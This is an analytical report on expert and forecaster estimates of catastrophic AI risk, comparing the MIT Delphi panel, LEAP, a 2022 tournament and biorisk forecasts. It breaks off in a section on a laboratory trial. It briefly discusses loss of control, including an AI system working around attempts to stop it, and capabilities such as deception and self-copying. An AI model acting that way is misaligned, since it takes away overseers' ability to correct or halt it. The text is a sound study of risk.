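In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This panel had 272 members from 37 countries, who answered between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantive research contributions. Of them, 102 worked at universities and nine at leading AI companies.

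The 24 risks are the subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which groups 1,725 risk descriptions from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains. The domains are discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human–computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves. The repository includes a subdomain because earlier frameworks described it, regardless of how large the risk is. Panel members rated only the risks they said they knew, about eight each on average, so the number of raters ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

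For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely each level was by late 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments keep their existing practices and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Here is part of the severity scale:

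| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

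The full scale has ten columns, including infrastructure and the environment, and its top level also covers other intangible harm on a civilizational scale, such as a worldwide loss of privacy. The research group MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could do several kinds of harm, so a risk needed to reach the top level in only one column to get the top rating.

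### Eighteen risks above 10%

Even the six risks below 10% under business as usual averaged above 5%. The table shows seven of the 24 risks, with 95% confidence intervals for the five with the highest average severity. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports the 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
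|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design, hacking and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

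For defenders of the short list, the encouraging result is at the top of the table. The two risks with the highest chance of catastrophe are the ones that contain biological weapons and cyberattack. But power centralization is close behind, and its interval includes both of the leaders' estimates. If the groups of raters are treated as independent, the gap of 3.5 points between dangerous capabilities and power centralization has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The gap of 8.7 points between dangerous capabilities and false information has a margin of about 7, so that difference is probably real. The panel could tell the top of the ranking from the middle, in other words, but not first place from third. (The intervals show only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't show whether the experts are right.)

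The scores for average severity are closer still. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all score 3.49 out of 5, power centralization scores 3.47 and false information 3.44. These close scores are almost no evidence against dominance, because of how the researchers calculate them. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that they number the severity levels from 1 to 5 and average them, weighted by probability. Each step on the scale can mean a hundredfold increase in loss, so the average cannot show how expected loss is divided among the risks. For example, a hazard certain to kill 50 people and a hazard with an even chance of harming nobody or killing two million would both score 3, but the expected deaths are 50 for the first and a million for the second.

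The researchers also asked all 272 experts to name up to three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, named by 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%), and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Weapons and cyberattacks thus received only about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three risks at random, and nearly three quarters of the panel left them out of their top three. This is hard to reconcile with a general belief among specialists that such attacks carry most of the danger. However, the question was about "causing harm", and an expert may reasonably worry more about a nearly certain harm than about an unlikely pandemic.

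### How much larger the leading catastrophes would have to be

The published figures let us calculate how much the catastrophes would have to differ in size for the usual three domains to dominate. The risks that most closely match those domains are dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and misalignment. Their chances of catastrophe under business as usual add up to 59.5 percentage points. The chances for the other 21 risks add up to at least 204 points, which assumes the lowest value the results allow for every risk missing from the table.

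If all catastrophes were the same size, the three risks would account for at most 23% of the expected loss. Their catastrophes would have to be at least 3.4 times as large as the others on average to account for half of it, and at least 31 times as large to account for 90%.

The top level of the scale is easily wide enough to include a difference that large. It runs from a million deaths to human extinction, a range of about 8,000 to 1, or in money from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. Someone could accept every probability in the study and still believe that biological risk dominates if they expected an engineered pandemic to kill 50 million people and most of the other catastrophes to be equivalent to about a million deaths. They would need a reason to expect such a gap, such as the ability of pathogens to reproduce, and the study doesn't provide one or rule one out.

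We can add the probabilities here because expected losses add up whether or not the catastrophes are linked. The sum doesn't give the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way. They didn't ask about the joint probability, and the catastrophes probably tend to occur together. If they were very closely linked, the chance of at least one could be little more than the chance of the most likely one. This affects how alarmed people should be, but it doesn't change the case against dominance.

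### Catastrophes made of small losses

The financial threshold weakens that case more. California's law counts the losses from a single incident, but the MIT scale did not require a catastrophe to be one event. Several experts read $100 billion as the total over five years, or $20 billion a year. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than that. Others thought the same of financial scams, or expected that it would be hard to keep the yearly cost of biased decisions below that amount. The researchers had set the threshold at $10 billion in pilot tests but raised it, partly because some risks already caused that much damage every year.

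The threshold also seems to count losses without subtracting gains. One panel member pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the harm would be "catastrophic" even in a future that was good for most people. The scale puts that loss in the same category as the deaths of a million people.

So some of the 18 risks may have reached 10% because experts expected steady, widespread losses to add up to more than a fixed sum. Fraud, discrimination and unemployment are the most likely examples. Such losses are at the bottom of the catastrophic level and would add little to a total that also included pandemics. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, so an expert who expected losses in that range and rounded up would have reported a catastrophe.

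The severity scale may understate some harms. Saeri and colleagues note that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in badness to more than 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, a risk that reaches the top level through dictatorship is larger than its probability suggests. The objection so far weakens the evidence on slow economic losses, but it may strengthen the evidence on power centralization.

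### One catastrophe in several categories

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both the dangerous capabilities and weapons categories. Other categories, such as competitive dynamics, describe causes of harm more than kinds of harm. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

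To take an extreme case, suppose the only possible catastrophe is a pandemic, with a 20% chance, caused by a pathogen designed with a model that a company released too early while racing its competitors under weak laws. The correct estimate would then be about 20% each for weapons, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure, so the ranking would look flat even though every death came from a biological catastrophe.

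The experts' comments suggest that some of this happened. One revised their scores for competitive dynamics after concluding that quite severe scenarios could be traced back to this risk. Another gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it is "a direct cause of other harms". A third did the opposite, rating lack of transparency low because they thought other categories already captured its effects. Because the experts counted in such different ways, nobody can correct the averages afterwards.

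Overlap cannot explain the whole result, though. If we remove the four categories that look most like causes or amplifiers of other harms (competitive dynamics, governance failure, lack of transparency, and interactions between many AI agents), at least 14 of the remaining 20 risks still reach 10%. Damage from the energy use of data centres has little to do with pathogens or hacking, and neither does most unemployment. Overlap makes the count of 18 less meaningful, but concern is still spread fairly broadly across the risks.

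The study also puts biological weapons, nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and malicious software in a single category, "Weapons and cyberattacks". Its 21% could consist mostly of pandemics or mostly of cyberattacks that cost $20 billion a year, and in the second case the figure would not support spending more on biosecurity. The study therefore cannot show that biological and cyber risks both belong on the short list.

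Combining them also affects the number of risks above 10%. The repository has six rows for socioeconomic and environmental harm but only one for all weapons and cyberattacks. Giving each weapon its own row and merging some of the social harms would have changed that number, even if the panel's views had stayed the same. Parts of loss of control appear under misalignment, dangerous capabilities, loss of human agency and interactions between AI agents, so the 17% for misalignment probably understates the panel's view of loss of control as a whole.

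### Who answered

People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than the average AI expert. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through referrals, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Specialists in a risk also tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than superforecasters do, and forecasting tournaments with a higher threshold have produced much lower estimates.

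The panel's self-selection is a good reason to doubt the level of the estimates, but whether a few risks dominate depends on each risk's share of the total. Suppose every expert exaggerated by a factor of two. Halving the figures would cut the number of risks above 10% from 18 to two (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks), but each risk's share would not change. Self-selection therefore undermines the study's most quoted result but not its flat ranking, provided that specialists in every field exaggerate about equally.

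Biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks may not dominate catastrophic AI risk. However, participants rated only the risks they knew, so comparing two risks partly means comparing two groups of people, and those who study a neglected risk might be especially inclined to think it is large. The question about top concerns is a useful check because everyone saw all 24 risks. Its results sometimes differ a lot from the ratings. For example, overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. But the concerns were also spread widely across the risks, so differences between groups of raters are unlikely to be the only reason for the flat ranking.

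A minority of experts can also have a large effect on an average. If nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and one puts it at 82%, the average is 10%. Saeri and colleagues found that the panel disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes, and they did not test the severity ratings for consensus. Their results therefore don't show that experts agree on a 10% chance for 18 risks.

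The method itself may have pushed the low estimates up. An expert with no opinion who spread the 100 points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, almost as much as the leading risks received. Even AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The severity scale had no column for harm to AI systems, and the researchers advise against reading much into the AI welfare ratings. If the format raised the smallest risks the most, it made the risks look closer together than the experts believed they were. This possibility weakens the case against dominance, though nobody can say by how much.

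The panel finished nine months before OpenAI judged that one of its models might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the experts might well rate cyberattack higher today.

### The ranking after mitigation

With pragmatic mitigations, the panel's estimates fell for every risk, and they fell most for the top-ranked risks. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 points and the one for weapons and cyberattacks by about 9, leaving both at 12%, the same as environmental harm. Inequality and unemployment, along with power centralization, stood at 11%. Misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, fell by 8 points to 9%. All 24 estimates were between 5% and 12%, and three of the five risks above 10% were social or environmental.

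The tie with environmental harm is imprecise because only 34 people rated that risk, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. If their answers varied as much as those on weapons, the business-as-usual figure of 17% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 6 for weapons. Environmental harm could plausibly rank near the top or much lower.

Taken at face value, the flatter ranking is evidence that biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks would not dominate after reasonable mitigation. But the panel also expected mitigation to cut about twice as many percentage points from the risk of dangerous capabilities as from that of environmental harm, which is a reason to direct those efforts at the leading risks. Even if the remaining risks are spread widely, a government could still do the most good by starting with biological, cyber and loss-of-control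 risks.

Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons for the larger falls. Mitigation may work better on those risks, it may already be under way, or a high estimate may have further to fall. The last reason can't be the whole explanation, because competitive dynamics and environmental harm both started at about 17%, but one fell by roughly 10 points and the other by 5. The experts seem to have thought that some risks were easier to reduce than others, but few of them rated environmental harm, so this comparison is uncertain.

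Environmental harm, inequality and power centralization may have stayed high because they depend on things a model's developer cannot easily change. Saeri and colleagues attribute much of the persistence to market structure and self-reinforcing advantages, which they see as matters for competition policy, labour protection and government. The panel still gave general-purpose developers high responsibility for nearly all 24 risks, at a median of 4 or 5 out of 5, so it evidently held them responsible for more than the hazards they can test for. Governments and regulators scored about the same.

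These results don't show that the targeted safeguards now in use would produce the expected reductions. The researchers deliberately kept the description of mitigation short, so one expert may have imagined filters on questions about pathogens while another imagined strict laws and international agreements. They also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. Experts expected mitigation to reduce the risk from competitive dynamics as much as any other risk in the study, which chatbot filters could not do.

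## Forecasting panels and surveys that split the risk by cause

The categories in the MIT study are broad, and its top severity level covers everything from a million deaths to extinction. Forecasters usually answer narrower questions, such as whether an event of a stated size will happen by a stated date. Their answers suggest that the leading cause depends heavily on the size of the event, so the hazards most likely to kill 50 people are a poor guide to those most likely to kill hundreds of millions.

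The most detailed recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in waves. *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 97 staff of policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Specialists in biology or security are not a separate group, which is a weakness when the panel compares a pathogen attack with a power grid attack.

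### Fifty deaths or a tenth of humanity

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about catastrophes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the general public 35%.

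Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They less often expected it to come from transport accidents or from people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

Only part of this ranking matches the usual three domains. Cyberattack is near the top, but biological weapons could appear only under deliberate weaponization, in the second tier. Infrastructure errors and transport accidents are mostly missing from the companies' policies. (Some infrastructure errors might count as loss of control under a generous definition, but most would be ordinary malfunctions.)

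The threshold explains much of this. It is 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which equates one death with $2 billion, compared with $20 million in California's law and $100,000 on the MIT scale. An event therefore qualifies much more easily by killing people than by destroying wealth. The NotPetya cyberattack did only a tenth of the required damage, but a faulty control system could meet the threshold by causing one bad train crash.

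The panel also forecast the chance that AI causes a far larger catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the people alive (roughly 800 million) die within five years. The table gives the median expert's estimates. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The middle row, which assumes neither scenario, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

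| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and the forecast for 2030 is more than 12 times as high. Optimists and pessimists both said this was because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever get this large, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

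The most likely events contribute very little to the expected deaths. A 2% chance of 800 million deaths by 2050 equals 16 million expected deaths. Smaller AI-driven events have a probability of about 60% by the same date. If exactly one happened, it would have to kill about 27 million people on average to contribute as much, which is far more than a train crash or power failure would kill.

By the panel's own estimates, its ranking of causes covers only a small share of the expected deaths. The institute's summary lists no causes for the larger catastrophe, but the order would probably be quite different. Infrastructure errors would rank lower, because an accidental fault usually stops spreading once engineers find it. Biological weapons would rank higher, because pathogens reproduce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI-enabled biorisk memo* reports a median expert estimate of 0.3% a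 year for the baseline risk, rising to 1.5% with certain AI capabilities. Loss of control would also rank higher if an AI system can work around attempts to stop it. Military systems are harder to place. A mistake by one could start a nuclear war, and that doesn't clearly belong to any of the usual three domains.

### The 2022 tournament

An earlier set of forecasts contains a real reversal of this kind. In 2022 the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the main threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Here are some of their median forecasts for 2100:

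| Threat | A tenth of humanity dies: experts | A tenth of humanity dies: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4% against 2.1%). But they thought AI was several times more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction over the same period.

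The comparison with engineered pathogens moved in the same direction. Superforecasters rated AI less than three times as likely as a pathogen to kill a tenth of humanity, but 38 times as likely to kill everyone. They seem to have expected that even a terrible pandemic would leave survivors. The experts did not share this view, and rated AI between three and four times as likely as a pathogen at both thresholds.

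The tournament treated AI and engineered pathogens as separate threats, and a pathogen that terrorists designed with an AI model could be counted under either. The table therefore doesn't give biology's share of the risk from AI, and its figures don't strongly support ranking loss of control above biological weapons.

Both groups barely changed their forecasts in response to the arguments. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. So part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile the world is in general. That part would affect how high someone's forecasts are more than how they divide the risk among causes.

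### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

LEAP gives one share, but it divides the risk only between AI and everything else. The institute divided each respondent's forecast of an AI catastrophe by the same person's forecast of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributes about 67% of the risk this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and roughly 30% if progress is slow.

Respondents who attributed a high share of the risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who attributed a low share to AI thought the main non-AI threats were substantial on their own. The two groups disagree partly about the future and partly about how to classify catastrophes with several causes.

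The institute describes the catastrophe it asked about as one "directly caused by AI". Panelists who read this strictly would have left out many biological attacks, because a human attacker is the direct cause. So the panel's figure may cover loss of control better than misuse, which is another reason not to use it to compare the two.

### Harm without a death toll

Wave 9 also covered the spread of authoritarianism, a harm that falls outside both of its catastrophe thresholds. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. With no assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay at roughly two through 2040. Assuming rapid AI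 progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian and a 5% chance that at least three would.

Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid AI progress strengthens tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. Some democracies might backslide for other reasons, so AI does not account for the whole 25%.

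That 25% is five times the panel's estimate of the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 under the same rapid progress. The two outcomes differ enormously in size, and someone who counts only deaths would give the political one almost no weight. But someone who thinks that two large democracies might stay authoritarian for generations could see it as a major part of the expected loss. That disagreement is about values, so it can't be resolved with forecasts. Still, experts consider the political outcome fairly likely, and it is the harm that biological, cyber and loss-of-control safeguards are least designed to prevent.

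### Why the panel and the MIT experts disagree

On their face, the two projects contradict each other. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of a 50-death event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. The MIT panel gave 21.5% to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by late 2030, and its threshold was a million deaths. If the first event includes the second, it can't be less likely. (The institute's wording is ambiguous, and 25% may be the overall chance by 2031. That would remove the contradiction for this one risk, but the MIT panel rated 23 others.)

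The smaller event does not really include the larger one, however. LEAP asked about an event, while some MIT experts added up losses over five years. LEAP's cybercrime forecasts show how much this matters. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, the median expert predicted $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Linear interpolation gives a total of about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. AI would cause only part of that, but an MIT expert who considered worldwide losses could easily have called the total catastrophic. LEAP would not count it, because the losses would come from a long series of small crimes. LEAP would also exclude the purely intangible harms that the MIT scale allowed.

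The two projects also summarized their answers differently. Saeri and colleagues published averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute published medians. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives both for an earlier survey of 1,321 AI researchers, who estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The average was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. If the MIT answers were equally skewed, their 21.5% average would correspond to a median of about 7%.

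The MIT figure of 21.5% also assumes no new safeguards, and it fell to 12% with them. LEAP's forecasters predicted what they expect to happen, presumably with some new safeguards in place. Applying both adjustments lowers the MIT figure to about 4%.

LEAP did not ask about a million deaths in Wave 9, but we can estimate roughly what its members would have said. If the chance of exceeding a given death toll follows a power law between the two events they did forecast, from 16% for 50 deaths to 0.3% for 800 million, then the tail exponent is about 0.24 and the chance of at least a million deaths by about 2030 is 1.5%. This estimate is crude because it relies on two points seven orders of magnitude apart, and the first includes some purely financial disasters. Still, 1.5% and 4% are close enough that financial and intangible harms could explain the difference.

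The different questions could therefore explain nearly all of the gap for a single risk, but they explain less of it for power centralization. The MIT panel gave an 18% chance that power centralization would lead to a catastrophe, such as permanent authoritarian rule, by 2030. LEAP's experts, even when they assumed rapid progress, gave only a slightly higher chance of two countries backsliding, although their forecast covered ten more years. Some MIT experts may have been thinking of financial losses here, and the use of averages again pushes the figure up. But the MIT panel, which was partly self-selected, was probably simply more worried. Saeri and colleagues say their figures reflect "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

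The MIT and LEAP rankings are easier to reconcile than their estimated levels of risk. MIT combined pandemics with hacking in one of its top two risks, while LEAP's forecasters separated cyberattacks from deliberate weaponization and named cyberattacks more often. Both projects set the financial threshold at $100 billion. This is modest evidence that cyberattacks raised the MIT figure more than biological weapons did. If so, the figure supports counting cyberattacks among the likely catastrophes, but not the claim that biology accounts for much of the expected loss.

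### Surveys that asked for the cause

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports an August 2020 survey that asked researchers to divide the risk themselves. It was sent to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organizations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They divided the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects, among several scenarios, which included AI takeover, war, deliberate misuse and an "other" option. Their answers varied widely, and Clarke and colleagues advise treating the results only as "signposts" to the scenarios that people find most plausible.

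One reason for this caution is that the scenarios overlapped, as MIT's categories did. It was also unclear what the category as a whole included. In the discussion below *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one of the survey's creators confirmed that a question covered catastrophes from using too little AI as well as too much, and acknowledged that the instructions should have been clear about this.

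The "other" option is the best feature of the design, because it lets respondents account for the long tail of unlisted risks, which a list of named risks like MIT's leaves out. But the number they give it is largely a guess about their own ignorance. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that current risk analysis is limited mainly by the inability to fill in the set of possible catastrophes. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. On this view, respondents will tend to give "other" too low a number.

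The survey's threshold also favours loss of control. A hostile AI system taking over the world would count automatically, but a pandemic that killed 50 million people would count only if it permanently ruined humanity's prospects, and almost no cyberattack would count by itself.

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models the extinction question from the survey of AI researchers, along with which of the four categories that Hendrycks and colleagues use was the most likely primary cause. Loss of control made up 88% of the answers, the AI race 10%, organizational failures 1%, and malicious use, which includes bioterrorism, 0%.

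Each model could name only one cause, so the 88% figure doesn't measure how much of the risk comes from loss of control. A thousand forecasters who each attribute 40% of the risk to loss of control, 30% to the race, 20% to misuse and 10% to organizational failures would all answer "loss of control".

The models' agreement is also weak evidence because they learned from much of the same text. The middle 90% of their risk estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the AI researchers. Kauk thinks the models probably reflect an average of what people have written, altered by the developers' training. The 88% therefore mostly shows that loss of control is the standard explanation of how AI could end humanity. Together with LEAP's ranking for the 50-death event, it is at least consistent with loss of control being the leading risk only at the highest thresholds.

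### How far to trust the forecasts

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes of this size, because none has happened. The closest substitute is people's record of forecasting AI progress, which is poor. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, according to the reference page *Expert Opinion*. AI reached that level in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the following 18 months or so of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less.

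This is a good reason to give LEAP's rapid scenario more weight than its members probably did. The superforecasters in the tournament more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction risk when they assumed that AI would match or transform human work by 2070. The same evidence is a weaker reason to distrust the forecasters' views about harm, because someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that societies adapt and that killing 800 million people is very hard.

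The groups are also small, and their members disagree. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a follow-up to the tournament, 22 people worked through their differences. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. With a gap that wide, a median can depend mostly on how many people from each camp the organizers invite. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between LEAP's experts made up roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half.

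Even forecasts of much smaller events differ between platforms. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users estimated the chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or do $1 billion of damage before 2032. The community's answer in Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* was 75% in early 2025. For 1,000 deaths or $200 billion it was 40% that October, as the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) shows. The lower figure is still about two and a half times LEAP's 16%, although the event is larger and the question excludes deliberate attacks. (Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so the people behind the two figures may not be the same.)

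AI systems may soon provide more forecasts than panels can. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard that combines forecasts from four leading models. The combined median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Both figures are well above the LEAP experts' 2% and 5%, and slightly above their forecasts for rapid progress. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

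The dashboard described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) also covers human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents. For each, the models forecast the chance of reaching several levels of harm, measured in deaths or in equivalent illness or economic damage. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. This design suits the question of dominance better than anything else discussed here, because it can show how the domains' ranking changes as harm increases. It would still need a rule for incidents that belong to two domains.

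A reliable split of catastrophic risk by cause would also need forecasters who are good at this kind of question. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how well this carries over to other kinds. One such kind is the conditional forecast, which estimates how likely one event is if another happens. A domain's share of catastrophic risk is a conditional forecast, such as how likely a catastrophe is to be biological if one happens. Researchers can test conditional forecasts on elections and stock markets, where results come in every year, and good scores there would be some reason to trust such a split.

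## Biological weapons: forecasts, laboratory trials and safeguards

If one domain holds most of the catastrophic risk from AI, it is probably biology, because pathogens reproduce and defences are slow. The COVID-19 vaccines arrived faster than any before them, yet mass vaccination began almost a year after scientists published the virus's genome. In its threat model for new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic expects damage at least ten times that of COVID-19, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The company considers extinction from a pathogen alone implausible, much as the superforecasters did in 2022. The case for biology as the dominant risk is therefore strongest when the threshold for catastrophe is millions of deaths, and weak when it is extinction.

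The probability of such an attack is much harder to estimate than its size. Anthropic gives each threat actor with ample resources a 1% to 10% chance of attempting a weapon of this kind, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a finished weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use within a decade. Multiplying these ranges gives each actor a 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 chance of carrying out an attack. Mowshowitz reports totals of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would correspond to about ten actors.

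If the weapon killed 100 million people, the expected loss would be 5,000 deaths per decade at the low end and 2 million at the high end, though neither figure separates out the deaths that AI would add. Biological risk could dominate at the high estimate but hardly at the low one. Mowshowitz thinks even the high estimate is too low, because large states have often attempted such programmes.

### A forecast with and without safeguards

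The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study that tried to isolate AI's effect on the risk of a human-caused epidemic. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. Participants then forecast the same risk under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

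| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under the combined safeguards, developers keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

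In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of them, or about 89%. The study's abstract lists the 0.4% alongside the 1.5%, and combining those two would give 92%, but they belong to different scenarios. (Both percentages compare medians, so they may differ from what a typical expert would have given for the reduction itself.)

These specialists' judgments are the best available evidence for targeted safeguards. Unlike the MIT panel, they judged the same risk with and without a specified set of measures, and they expected those measures to remove most of the risk that AI had added.

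Biology's share of the total can be roughly estimated from expected deaths. Cirillo and Taleb's corrected estimate is that epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people kill about 20 million on average. If human-caused epidemics followed the same pattern, the extra 0.95 percentage points would mean about 190,000 expected deaths a year, or 4.8 million over 25 years. The safeguards would prevent about 170,000 of the yearly deaths. LEAP's forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity implies at least 16 million expected deaths by 2050. Biology would account for 23% of the two figures combined if none of those 16 million deaths came from pathogens, and 100% if all of them did. On these forecasts, biology could dominate or be one of several large risks.

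The forecast has weaknesses as evidence about safeguards. Nobody has observed the predicted reduction, and the headline figure covers the whole package, so it doesn't show how much a chatbot filter would achieve alone. DNA screening, which is not an AI safeguard, would hinder even an attacker who had never used a chatbot. Its value is therefore a good reason to concentrate on biology, but not necessarily on AI developers.

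### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests).

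Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks. Three of these (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) were the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions.

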